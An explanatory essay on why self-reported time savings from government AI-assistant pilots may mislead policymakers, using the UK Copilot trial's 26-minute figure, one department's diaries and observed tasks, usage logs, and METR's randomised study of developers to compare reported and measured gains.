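# Why self-reported productivity gains from AI pilots may mislead policymakers

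## What is a self-reported productivity gain, and what would a measured one be?

Since 2024, several governments have given some of their staff an AI assistant, a program that drafts, summarises and answers questions in ordinary language, and published how much working time it saved. UK civil servants who tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in the last three months of 2024 saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Pennsylvania state employees who had ChatGPT for up to a year put their saving at 95 minutes a day, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025). Japanese government staff who used the Gennai platform at least once a week saved an estimated 1.83 hours (about 110 minutes) a week, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足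 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026).

Staff estimated their own savings in a survey, and their employers averaged the answers and published the result. Each of these figures is a self-reported gain: the time workers say a tool has saved, or the output or quality they say it has added. A measured gain is the difference in time, output or quality between work done with the tool and similar work done without it, based on clocks, records, logs or independent grading. The two may well agree. But a government deciding whether to buy licences for a whole workforce, or to trim a budget in expectation of savings, usually has only the self-reported gain. It needs to know how far that figure can stand in for a measured one.

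### Time, output, quality and productivity

Suppose a policy officer writes briefing notes for a minister. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Without an AI assistant, she spends 60 minutes reading, 45 drafting and 15 checking, two hours in all. With one, drafting takes 10 minutes, but checking takes 30 because she has to confirm facts she didn't put there herself. She saves 35 minutes on drafting but only 20 on the whole note. If a survey form has a box for "time saved", she could honestly write either number.

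Those 20 minutes are a change in *task time*, the time from starting a piece of work to finishing it. *Output* is how many notes the office completes. *Quality* is whether a note's facts are right, whether anything important is missing, and whether the minister can use it in the five minutes before a meeting. *Productivity* is output, adjusted for quality, per unit of labour and other inputs. Labour includes everyone who works on the note, such as the manager who clears it, and the other inputs include the licence fee.

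Drafting briefings faster does not necessarily produce more of them. If the minister wants one note for each meeting, the number of meetings determines the number of notes. If one director has to read every note and can read only six a day, faster drafting just adds to the director's backlog. The officer may spend the 20 minutes she saves on email, or on reading another source, which improves the notes but doesn't increase their number.

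A faster draft also isn't necessarily a better one. Suppose the assistant saves the officer 20 minutes by producing a smooth draft, but the draft repeats an out-of-date statistic that the manager spends 25 minutes finding and fixing. The officer's survey answer is true, but the office has lost five minutes overall. Self-reports can also understate gains. If an officer spends the same two hours as before but writes a much stronger note, her productivity has risen, but a survey question about minutes saved won't measure the improvement.

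Finance ministries also distinguish other savings from *cashable savings*, which let an organisation spend less money, for example on overtime or contractors. Twenty minutes of freed time is not a cashable saving by itself, but enough freed time in the right place might become one.

### The comparison that nobody can observe

A saving is a difference between two durations. Write $T_i(1)$ for the time that note $i$ takes with the tool and $T_i(0)$ for the time the same note would have taken without it. The saving is

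$$s_i = T_i(0) - T_i(1).$$

The officer writes the note once. If she uses the tool, $T_i(1)$ is the time she took, and $T_i(0)$ is the *counterfactual*, the time she would have taken without it. No worker observes both for the same task. Writing the note again by hand would not reveal $T_i(0)$, because she would already have read the papers and would know what she wanted to write. The saving she reports is her guess at $T_i(0)$ minus her memory of $T_i(1)$.

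An estimate of how long a task would have taken without AI means little if nobody would have done the task. For example, an officer who uses an assistant to summarise 300 consultation responses might report ten hours saved, because reading them all would have taken ten hours. If she would never have read them all, she has saved no time but has done something new, which may be worth more or less than ten hours of her time. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) lists this among the difficulties of evaluating AI, because there may be no obvious earlier state to compare with when a tool makes an entirely new activity possible.

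Evaluators can't observe how long the same work would have taken without the tool, so they estimate it using a baseline or a comparison group. A *baseline* is a record of how long notes took before the tool arrived. It fails if anything else changed in the meantime, for instance if a new minister prefers shorter notes. A *comparison group* is a team doing similar work without the tool, and it fails if that team was always faster or slower.

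Using a baseline and a comparison group together gives a better estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pilot team's average time per note falls from 120 minutes to 95, while a comparison team's falls from 110 to 100. The baseline alone would put the saving at 25 minutes, and comparing the two teams only after the pilot would put it at 5. Subtracting the comparison team's fall from the pilot team's gives 25 − 10 = 15 minutes. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*, and it is right only if both teams' times would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This assumption is often shaky when the pilot team volunteered.

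Randomisation removes the need for it. In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets the tool, or which tasks do. The people with the tool and the people without it then differ only by luck and by the tool, and luck matters less as the groups grow. On average, the untreated group's time is what the treated group's time would have been:

$$E[T(0)\mid \text{tool}] = E[T(0)\mid \text{no tool}].$$

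So the gap between the two group averages estimates the average saving, even though every individual saving stays invisible.

*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises officials to consider experiments first and to rule out only those that are infeasible or inappropriate. Experiments are easier with software than with most public programmes because an office can switch access on and off for each person. The office can randomly choose who gets the tool, or give it to everyone eventually but randomly choose who gets it early, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison group. It can also give everyone access on the same day and randomly choose who receives training and encouragement to use it.

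A randomised trial still measures the tool against a particular alternative, and the guidance asks evaluators to describe exactly what "business as usual" was. This matters more for AI than for something like a new tax form, because a control group can easily get hold of AI anyway. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) list this problem among others in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how AI changes human performance, nearly all of them randomised trials. If half the staff without Copilot are using a chatbot on their phones, the trial compares an official assistant with an unofficial one, and a small difference would not show that AI is useless.

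### What each kind of evidence can show

The list below ranks kinds of productivity evidence by how much they can show about whether a tool changed an organisation's work, from least to most.

1. Opinion surveys. Staff tick a box to say that the tool helps, or that it passes some threshold. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reported that a quarter of UK civil servants who answered an annual staff survey credited AI with saving them at least an hour a week. Answers like these are good evidence of whether people value a tool and weak evidence of how much it does.
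2. Recalled minutes. Staff give a number or pick a band, such as one to three hours. The 26 minutes, the 95 minutes and the 1.83 hours all belong here. Numbers can be averaged and multiplied by a headcount, which makes them look firmer than opinions, but they come from the same memories.
3. Task diaries. Staff write down each task and how long it took, soon after doing it. Less depends on memory. The time without the tool is still imaginary, unless the diary also covers comparable tasks done by hand.
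4. Usage logs, the automatic records of when and how often people used a tool. These cover everybody, including those who ignore surveys, and nobody has to remember anything. They contain no savings at all. Forty requests in a day may mean that the assistant is indispensable or that it took eight attempts to get each answer right.
5. Observed tasks. A researcher sets a task, times it and has someone grade the result, ideally without knowing which drafts involved AI. This yields a real measured gain for that task. If participants chose for themselves whether to use the tool, though, the faster ones may just be faster writers.
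6. Randomised trials with recorded output. Chance assigns the tool, people do their ordinary jobs, and the organisation's own records supply the results. This is the best evidence available that a tool caused a change.
7. Organisation-level output: cases closed, waiting times, error rates, money spent. Here the manager's 25 minutes of corrections finally count, as does the pile on the director's desk. But a department's output moves for many reasons, and without a comparison group or a randomised roll-out a good year proves very little about the tool.

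The order is rough, since a study can be strong in one respect and poor in another. Paskov and colleagues separate three properties. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it is meant to measure. Internal validity is whether the tool caused the difference. External validity is whether the result holds for other people and places. A laboratory trial in which students summarise a two-page article may have excellent internal validity but provide little evidence about the tool's effect in a ministry. A department's annual statistics can be close to what a minister wants to know but give no way to tell what caused them.

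Results vary with the type of study. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on generative AI and work, found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in randomised trials under controlled conditions, and 15 to 30% in field experiments, where people do their real jobs. Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers use a comparison that arose without them, such as a staggered roll-out. The review interprets the decline as a sign that fitting a tool into a working organisation is hard. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in their tasks, and more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined ones, so the type of study cannot explain the whole decline. Nearly all of this work also predates the tools of 2026. Even so, the gains are substantial in both controlled trials and field experiments, so distrust of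 surveys does not justify assuming that the true gain is zero.

### Four parts of a reported gain

Suppose a pilot ends and staff report an average saving of $R$ minutes a day. That number is a sum:

$$R = L + S + N + E$$

- $L$ is the lasting average effect across the workforce: what the tool would save per person per day if everyone had it and its use had settled down. This is usually the number a budget needs.
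- $S$ is the difference due to who took part. It is the lasting saving among the people whose answers make up the figure, minus $L$. *Selection bias* enters here, because those who join a pilot differ from those who do not, and so does *non-response bias*, because those who answer the survey differ from those who ignore it.
- $N$ is the temporary effect of novelty and observation: what those people really saved during the pilot, minus what they would save in the long run. A *novelty effect* is a change that comes from a tool being new and fades with familiarity. An *observer effect*, often called the Hawthorne effect, comes from knowing that one is being studied.
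- $E$ is the error in people's estimates: what they reported minus what they really saved at the time. When researchers have measured the same people on the same work, they can calculate this as the *perception gap*, the self-reported gain minus the measured gain.

The equation holds by construction, since each term starts where the one before it stops. It does not show which terms are large. The boundary between $N$ and $E$ needs care because excitement about a new tool can affect both. Any change it causes in how people work belongs in $N$, while any increase it causes in their estimates of the gain belongs in $E$, because timing the work would not detect it.

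$S$, $N$ and $E$ can each be negative, and so lower the result rather than inflate it. The staff with the most routine writing, who stand to gain most, may be too busy to volunteer. People are often slower with a tool while they are still learning it. Workers may forget dozens of two-minute savings, or keep quiet about large ones if they suspect job cuts will follow. $L$ can also be negative, if a tool creates more checking than it removes.

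Here are two invented departments of 1,000 people, both of which publish a saving of 30 minutes a day.

| Minutes per person per day (invented) | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting average effect across the workforce ($L$) | 12 | 38 |
| Difference due to who took part ($S$) | +8 | −6 |
| Temporary effect of novelty and observation ($N$) | −3 | +3 |
| Error in people's estimates ($E$) | +13 | −5 |
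| Reported gain ($R$) | 30 | 30 |

In Department A, the tool would save the average employee 12 minutes a day in the long run. The volunteers write more than their colleagues, so it would save them 20. They are still learning during the pilot, so they save 17, but in the closing survey they estimate 30. In Department B, the busiest writers stay out of the pilot, and the participants try a little harder because someone is watching and forget many of the small savings.

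Multiplied by headcount, the published figure comes to 500 hours a day in each department. The lasting effect is 200 hours in Department A and about 633 in Department B. A finance official who halved every reported gain, assuming that people exaggerate, would estimate 250 hours for each department, which is too high for Department A and far too low for Department B.

The survey supplies only $R$, which leaves one equation with four unknowns, so separating them takes other data. Timing the participants' work against a proper comparison gives $E$. Choosing participants at random from the whole workforce, and getting nearly all of them to answer, brings $S$ close to zero. Measuring again a year later helps to estimate $N$, although the software will also have changed by then. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often fail to distinguish how well people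 use AI now from how well they will use it after a few years of practice. $L$ also depends on the assistant and on how practised the workforce is, so a lasting effect estimated for a 2024 assistant would differ for a better assistant or a more practised workforce.

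## How was the figure of 26 minutes a day produced, and did closer checks support it?

The figure of 26 minutes a day came from a single multiple-choice question. The Government Digital Service, the UK government's central technology unit, gave 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Welsh Government, a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and the meetings program Teams. Each organisation committed to at least 1,000 licences, and none had tried the tool with more than 300 people before.

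Near the end of the trial, 7,115 of those people estimated in a survey how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They picked from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts then replaced each answer with the midpoint of its band, and counted the top band, which has no midpoint, as 60 minutes. The average over everyone who answered was 26 minutes. The analysts also scaled this up to 13 working days a year, which assumes that the saving recurs every working day.

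The unit also had feedback forms, success stories from departments, five focus groups and Microsoft dashboard data on 14,500 of the users, but it used none of these to calculate the 26-minute figure.

### A form with no box for lost time

The survey had no option for people whom Copilot slowed down. An official who lost ten minutes a day correcting its drafts had to choose "none or less than 5 minutes", the same answer as a colleague who never opened Copilot. Time lost therefore could not offset time saved in the average.

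On a form like this, even unbiased guesses produce an apparent saving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool saves nobody any time, but half the staff think it saves them 15 minutes a day and half think it costs them 15 minutes. The first half tick a band around 15 minutes. The others have to tick the bottom band, which an analyst scores as 0 or 2.5 minutes. The average reported saving is then between 7.5 and 9 minutes a day.

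The missing box probably distorted the actual survey's average less than that, because only 17% of respondents had noticed no clear saving. If all of them had been losing 15 minutes a day, the average would fall from 26 minutes to about 23.

The cap on the top band, by contrast, pushed the average down. More than a third of respondents reported saving over half an hour a day, and some of them chose the top band. If a tenth of all respondents were in that band and actually saved 90 minutes each, counting them as saving 60 lowered the average by three minutes. The cap also keeps one respondent who claims to save five hours a day from inflating the average. Using midpoints adds another error, in an unknown direction, because people within a band may cluster near one end of it.

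Each of these faults shifts the figure by a few minutes, and they partly cancel out. The lack of a comparison matters much more. The Government Digital Service had no group working without Copilot and no record of how long the same tasks had taken before, so respondents had to estimate the time they would have needed without the tool. To answer well, an official had to recall up to three months of emails, meetings and documents, imagine doing each of them by hand, subtract the time she had actually taken, and spread the result over all her working days, including those on which she hadn't used Copilot. The unit offered bands because it recognised how hard this was, but bands only made the question easier to answer and didn't make the answer more accurate.

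The differences between groups are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Microsoft's summary of the trial, which fairly called it a "user perception study", put the average saving at 11 minutes a day for tax staff and more than 35 for people in project delivery. The professions least satisfied with Copilot and those least familiar with AI reported the smallest savings. The Government Digital Service took the link with familiarity as a reason for training, and it may well be right. But the same pattern would also appear if people who like a tool overestimate the time it saves, and the survey had no way to distinguish between these explanations.

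### From 7,115 answers to 20,000 licences

The people who answered made up 36% of those with licences. If the other 64% saved an average of $x$ minutes a day, the average for all licence holders was

$$0.36 \times 26 + 0.64\,x \approx 9 + 0.64\,x.$$

If the majority who didn't respond saved no time, the average saving was about 9 minutes a day. It would be lower only if they lost time on balance.

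The assumption is harsh, because many of them used the tool. Over most of the trial, Microsoft's dashboard counted about 80% of licence holders as active, meaning that they had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. Use was higher among survey respondents, of whom 39% used Copilot several times a day and another 43% several times a week. Only 2% had never used it.

The 80% also gives a rough ceiling. If every active licence holder saved as much as the average respondent who used the tool (26 ÷ 0.98, or about 26.5 minutes a day), the average for all licence holders would be about 21 minutes. This is generous, since it assumes that even someone who opened Copilot once in November saved that much every day. So even if respondents judged their own savings perfectly, the average across all 20,000 licences was probably between 9 and 21 minutes a day. That is still worthwhile, but multiplying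 26 minutes by the number of licences would overstate the total.

Microsoft described the reported savings as equivalent to giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back, every year. It seems to have reached that figure by multiplying 13 days per person by 20,000 people, then dividing by 230 working days a year. The 7,115 people who had reported anything account for about 400 of those years.

### The authors' own cautions

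The Government Digital Service stated plainly that the savings were self-reported, and advised readers to set them beside other research on what such figures are worth. It also listed several problems with the trial:

- Some licences did not reach staff until the end of the first month, and Christmas disrupted the last one, so for some people a three-month trial was a good deal shorter.
- Each department ran its own support and training, and staff in different places had quite different experiences.
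- Staff knew that they would lose access at the end, which may have put some off learning the tool. Others were too busy to train.
- Microsoft added features and renamed one of the applications while the trial was going on.

The Government Digital Service said that none of this changed the overall positive outcome. Nearly everything on the list would have reduced the use of Copilot, and so the time saved. The Government Digital Service gave much less space to the possibility that people overestimated their savings. It also acknowledged that it could not find out how staff had spent the time they saved.

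The ministerial statement that announced the result, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), left out some of this caution and described people as "saving an average of 26 minutes per day".

### One department's diaries

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, checked more closely and reported the results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff, then asked the licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. About a third did, and 300 of them agreed to let analysts use their diaries.

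The diary-keepers logged each task they used Copilot for, 1,424 in all. For each, they recorded how many hours it took and how many they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also noted whether they used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence.

This was a clear improvement on the survey. Staff had to remember days instead of months, they judged one task at a time, and they could record time lost as well as time saved. But they still had to guess how long each task would have taken without Copilot. Some people also typed minutes into a box meant for hours, so that 30 minutes became 30 hours, and others entered several tasks as one. The analysts checked the comments on suspicious entries and excluded 13 of those entries.

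The analysts also corrected the claimed savings, which few pilots attempt. They ignored the claimed saving and counted the time spent on the task as a loss if someone had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. The table gives average hours saved per task before and after these corrections.

| Task | Entries | As reported | Unused outputs corrected | Extra tasks corrected too |
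|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Searching for information | 56 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Asking simple questions | 124 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
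| Reviewing code | 17 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Other | 83 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Writing emails | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising emails | 152 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Checking own writing | 88 | – | – | 0.1 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The time saved on drafting barely changes, because most people who used Copilot to draft something needed the document anyway and used the result. The saving falls from 2.0 hours to 0.6 for data analysis and from 2.1 to 0.5 for brainstorming. For images, a large saving becomes a loss.

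Two rows in the diary results differ from the larger survey. Survey respondents estimated that Copilot saved them 9 minutes on tasks such as scheduling meetings and 19 minutes on presentations. Few people used it for presentations, so the Government Digital Service saw room for further gains there. In the diaries, Copilot saved no time on presentations after the corrections, and using it for scheduling lost more than half an hour each time, though the scheduling result is based on only 14 entries.

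When the analysts plotted the raw answers for each type of task, every plot centred on roughly zero hours saved, and most of the extreme values were positive. So a fairly small number of large claimed savings must have pulled the averages up.

The department did not publish a figure for minutes per day, but the table contains nearly everything needed to work one out. Multiplying each average by its number of entries, and dividing by 300 people and five working days, gives about 56 minutes a day as reported. Correcting for unused outputs brings it down to 47, and correcting for extra tasks as well brings it to about 25. (The table's rounding could move each total by up to three minutes.)

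The corrected diary figure of 25 minutes is close to the survey's 26 but only weakly supports it. Both numbers come from the minority of staff who chose to respond, and both depend on their guesses about work without Copilot. If the licence holders who kept no diary saved nothing, the corrected figure for the department drops to about 8 minutes. It is also unclear whether survey respondents had already subtracted time for discarded drafts and extra tasks. If they hadn't, their 26 minutes should be compared with the uncorrected diary figure of 56, which is more than twice as high.

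### Did the corrections go too far?

The corrections halve the total, so it matters whether they are right. For a task that an official would never have done without Copilot, the time without the tool, $T(0)$, is zero, so her saving is

$$0 - T(1) = -T(1),$$

which is what the analysts entered. As an account of her time this is exactly right. If she spends 20 minutes on an analysis that she would otherwise have skipped, her day is 20 minutes fuller.

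It is too harsh as a measure of productivity because it treats the new work as worthless. She may have skipped the analysis in the past only because it took two hours, and at 20 minutes it may be well worth doing. Some of the extra tasks were surely people trying out a new tool for fun, and the images look like an example, but the extra data analysis is harder to dismiss. The diaries didn't measure the value of the extra work, so the loss of 1.1 hours per entry in that row can't show whether Copilot was wasting analysts' time or letting them do more analysis.

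The question's wording caused another problem. Staff had to say whether they would have done the task *this week* without a licence. An official who used Copilot to finish a task she had planned for the following week could truthfully answer no. The analysts would then count that task as extra work, even though she had only done it earlier and Copilot may have saved her time.

Unused outputs are also hard to account for. Suppose someone spends 10 minutes getting a poor draft out of Copilot, gives up, and writes the document herself in an hour. She has lost 10 minutes. But the diary had a box for how long the task took to complete, and she might reasonably enter 70 minutes, which the analysts would then record as a loss of 70. If she entered only the 10 minutes she spent with Copilot, the correction works.

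So the corrected figure probably understates the benefit to the people who kept diaries, if their guesses were sound. The uncorrected figure includes hours that nobody saved. The department recommends the corrected figures, which seem the better choice for measuring time saved, as long as readers remember that these figures leave out any benefit from extra work.

Neither version includes the time colleagues later spent dealing with Copilot's mistakes. In about half of the entries for emails and meeting summaries, staff reported spending less time checking than they would have without Copilot. This may be because the drafts were cleaner, but staff may also have just checked less. Of the diary-keepers, 22% had at some point caught Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact.

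### Eleven people on a video call

The department's evaluators knew that enthusiasts might exaggerate, so in February and March 2025 they tested some of the savings directly. Two researchers watched over screen share as 11 people did made-up work tasks. Six people analysed a small dataset in Excel, then presented the results on a PowerPoint slide, three with Copilot and three without. The other five compared two reports in a written summary, then wrote a short email about it, three with Copilot and two without. The researchers timed the tasks from recordings. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked each piece of work from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for quality.

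| Task | People (with / without) | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy (with / without) | Quality (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 3 / 3 | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 3 / 3 | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Summary of reports | 3 / 2 | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Email | 3 / 2 | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

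Copilot did best on the summaries, which people finished 29 minutes faster and did better. The slides show why time alone is a poor guide. People with Copilot finished theirs nearly eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 for accuracy against a perfect 5. Correcting such a slide before showing it to a director might well take longer than the eight minutes saved. The slides also depended on the Excel work just before them, so some of the errors may have started there. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), the department's own summary, listed PowerPoint among the tasks on which Copilot saved no time, which agrees with the diaries but not with the recordings.

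These groups are tiny. In a group of three, one person who takes 15 minutes longer than usual raises the average by five minutes, which is more than the difference in the Excel task. Only two people wrote summaries without Copilot, so a single slow reader could account for a large part of the 29 minutes. Copilot was also not randomly assigned. The people without it were colleagues whom the diary-keepers had named as doing similar jobs, and they may have been better or worse at Excel to begin with. The marking may not have been fully blind, because some of the people with Copilot added the department's AI disclaimer to their work.

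The evaluation concluded that the observed tasks showed trends similar to the diaries, which suggested that bias had only a small effect on the reported savings. A sample of 11 people is too small to support that conclusion, and the two sets of figures don't agree especially well. Diary-keepers reported saving 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, on an email, while the recordings showed a saving of 13 seconds. The diaries show a saving on data analysis with or without the corrections, but in the observed tasks the people with Copilot did it more slowly and worse. Only summarising shows a large saving in both. Part of the mismatch comes from the design, since a task that has to fit into a one-hour session can't save two hours. The researchers also couldn't stage a meeting, so they never tested meeting summaries, which make up more than a quarter of the corrected hours in the diaries.

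The observed tasks were too few to show whether the diary-keepers were wrong, and the evaluators asked readers to treat the results with caution.

### About one action a day

The usage logs cover far more people than the diaries or the recordings. According to Microsoft's dashboard, users in the department took an average of 72 Copilot actions each during the pilot. Over 63 working days that is 1.14 actions a day. For this rate of use to save 26 minutes a day, each action would have to save

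$$\frac{26}{1.14} \approx 23 \text{ minutes}.$$

A single Copilot action could save 23 minutes in some cases, such as turning an hour-long meeting into a page of notes. But writing and summarising emails made up more than a fifth of the diary entries, and it is hard to see how Copilot could save that much time on most emails.

The dashboard also gives the share of licence holders who used Copilot on a given day, which doesn't depend on how Microsoft counts actions. On an average working day, 30% used it. If the other 70% saved nothing that day, those users would have needed to save about 87 minutes each for the department's average to reach 26. Over a week, the share rises to 64%. The trial-wide rate of about 80% counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in a month, so it is consistent with most people not using it on most days.

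The comparison is rough. The logs come from one department, whereas the 26 minutes is an average over 12 organisations, and staff elsewhere may have used Copilot more. The 63 days include annual leave and the days off of part-time staff. If people were at work on nine of every ten of those days, the saving needed per action falls to about 21 minutes. An action may also be only one attempt at a task. If a typical task takes three attempts, and each counts as an action, each task has to save more than an hour.

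Most important, survey respondents used Copilot more than the average licence holder. An official who uses it four times a day needs to save only six or seven minutes each time to reach 26, which is easy to believe. The logs are therefore consistent with what respondents reported about themselves, but they make it very hard to believe that the average licence holder in this department was saving 26 minutes a day.

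Two other departments tried to allow for such problems and got lower figures. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random in a later trial. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, it estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day, after adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered. That estimate was still based on what staff reported. The Department for Work and Pensions also surveyed a comparison group, and its *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) put the saving at 19 minutes a day. Both numbers fall between the 9 and 21 minutes that the original survey implies for all licence holders. The trials differed too much for this to be conclusive, but it suggests that 26 minutes was too high as an average for everyone with a licence, and that the true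 average was well above zero.

### What "no evidence of improved productivity" meant

According to its executive summary, the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Most of the press coverage concerned this finding. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) had a headline about time savings "but no productivity improvement". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* had "No Evidence of Productivity Gains", which is closer to the original wording, though many readers will have taken the two headlines to mean the same thing.

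The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence of a productivity gain in its evaluation, but it barely looked for one. It explained in the body of the evaluation that productivity gains were not a key aim and that it had therefore collected limited data on them. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reported this below its headline. The evaluators did not count briefings, cases or anything else the department produces. They had no data on the licence holders from before the pilot, and they included people without licences only in the observed tasks and one small group discussion.

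That discussion was the source for the rest of the sentence in the executive summary, which says that colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the productivity of those who had it. There were six of these colleagues, five in a focus group and one who replied by email. They probably could not have noticed a saving of 26 minutes, which is about 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. Even if a team turned all of that time into extra work, it would produce only 53 briefings in a month instead of 50.

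The 13 licence holders the evaluators interviewed were more positive, though they often described benefits other than increased output. Some had used the saved time for work they considered more valuable, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. An official with a hearing disability could relax a little in meetings because Copilot would record anything she missed. Benefits like hers are real, but they would not show up in a count of briefings or a figure for minutes saved.

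The evaluation therefore does not show whether Copilot raised the department's productivity. In September 2025, nine months after the pilot ended, Thomas and Woolgar wrote that the department was still assessing whether the licences were worth their cost.

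## What happens when workers' own estimates are checked against a clock?

In the best-known test, programmers believed that AI had cut their task times by a fifth, but it had increased them by almost a fifth. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the test at METR, a non-profit research institute that studies what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The researchers randomly assigned which tasks could involve AI and obtained a time for every task, and the same programmers then estimated how much time AI had saved them. By contrast, the UK trade department had compared recordings with diaries for only 11 people and had not randomly assigned who used Copilot.

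### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

The 16 developers all contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. They knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years and made 1,500 changes on average. The average project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

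Developers first listed real tasks, preferably of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed, which left 136 completed tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, developers couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into three. They did each task, usually recording their screens, and submitted the code to their project, where another developer normally reviewed it. They then wrote down how long they had actively worked, including time spent on any corrections the reviewer wanted. After their last task, they estimated how much AI had changed their times overall.

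When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's AI models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings METR examined, developers used no AI model in about one in six, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than of using it.

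### A gap of 39 percentage points

Some tasks are simply longer than others, and the coin flip happened to put slightly longer ones on the AI side. Comparing the raw averages would have put the slowdown at 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with the forecasts that developers had made before the coin flip:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The percentage change in time due to AI, $e^{\beta} - 1$, was a 19% increase. In a later update, METR (2026) reported a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, of 2% to 39%.

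Nobody had predicted this result, including the outside experts METR asked to forecast it. METR had told them about the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and had offered them money for accurate forecasts.

| Source of the figure | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
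| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Recorded times | +19% |

The developers reported a gain of 20%, and the measured gain was −19% because the tasks took longer, so the perception gap was

$$20 - (-19) = 39 \text{ percentage points}.$$

METR usually rounds this to 40. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers' answers implied about 80 minutes with it, and the records implied 119. If the true slowdown was at the low end of the interval, the gap was 22 points, and at the high end it was 59. (Both figures take the developers' average answer as exact, although it came from only 16 people.)

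The wording of the question doesn't explain the gap. The UK Copilot survey had no option for lost time, but METR's developers could easily report a loss. They entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if half as fast, and 1 if it had made no difference. Their average estimate of the speedup fell only from 24% to 20% after they had used the tools on real work.

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, on large, mature projects, among people who had far more knowledge of the code than the models could draw on. METR's follow-up in late 2025 already pointed towards a speedup. The gap between estimated and measured time is a separate finding, because people could overestimate the benefit of a tool that halves their working time just as they could with one that slows them down. Only new trials, with newer tools and other kinds of work, can show whether they do.

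In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) called people's poor estimates of AI speedup a much more robust takeaway from the trial than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero at one end, but all of it is far from the developers' own estimates. METR still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it was confident in the measurement and thought a real effect should be stated clearly.

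### Objections to the trial

The developers timed themselves, which seems like a serious flaw in a study about the unreliability of self-reports, so METR recalculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings. On the tasks that had recordings, the slowdown was 24% using the developers' own times and 25% using the recordings.

The people who misjudged AI's effect by 39 points still kept good time sheets. Writing down how long a task took is fairly easy just after finishing it. Estimating AI's effect at the end was much harder, because they also had to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Self-recorded times can therefore support a measured gain, provided that something like METR's coin flip supplies the comparison.

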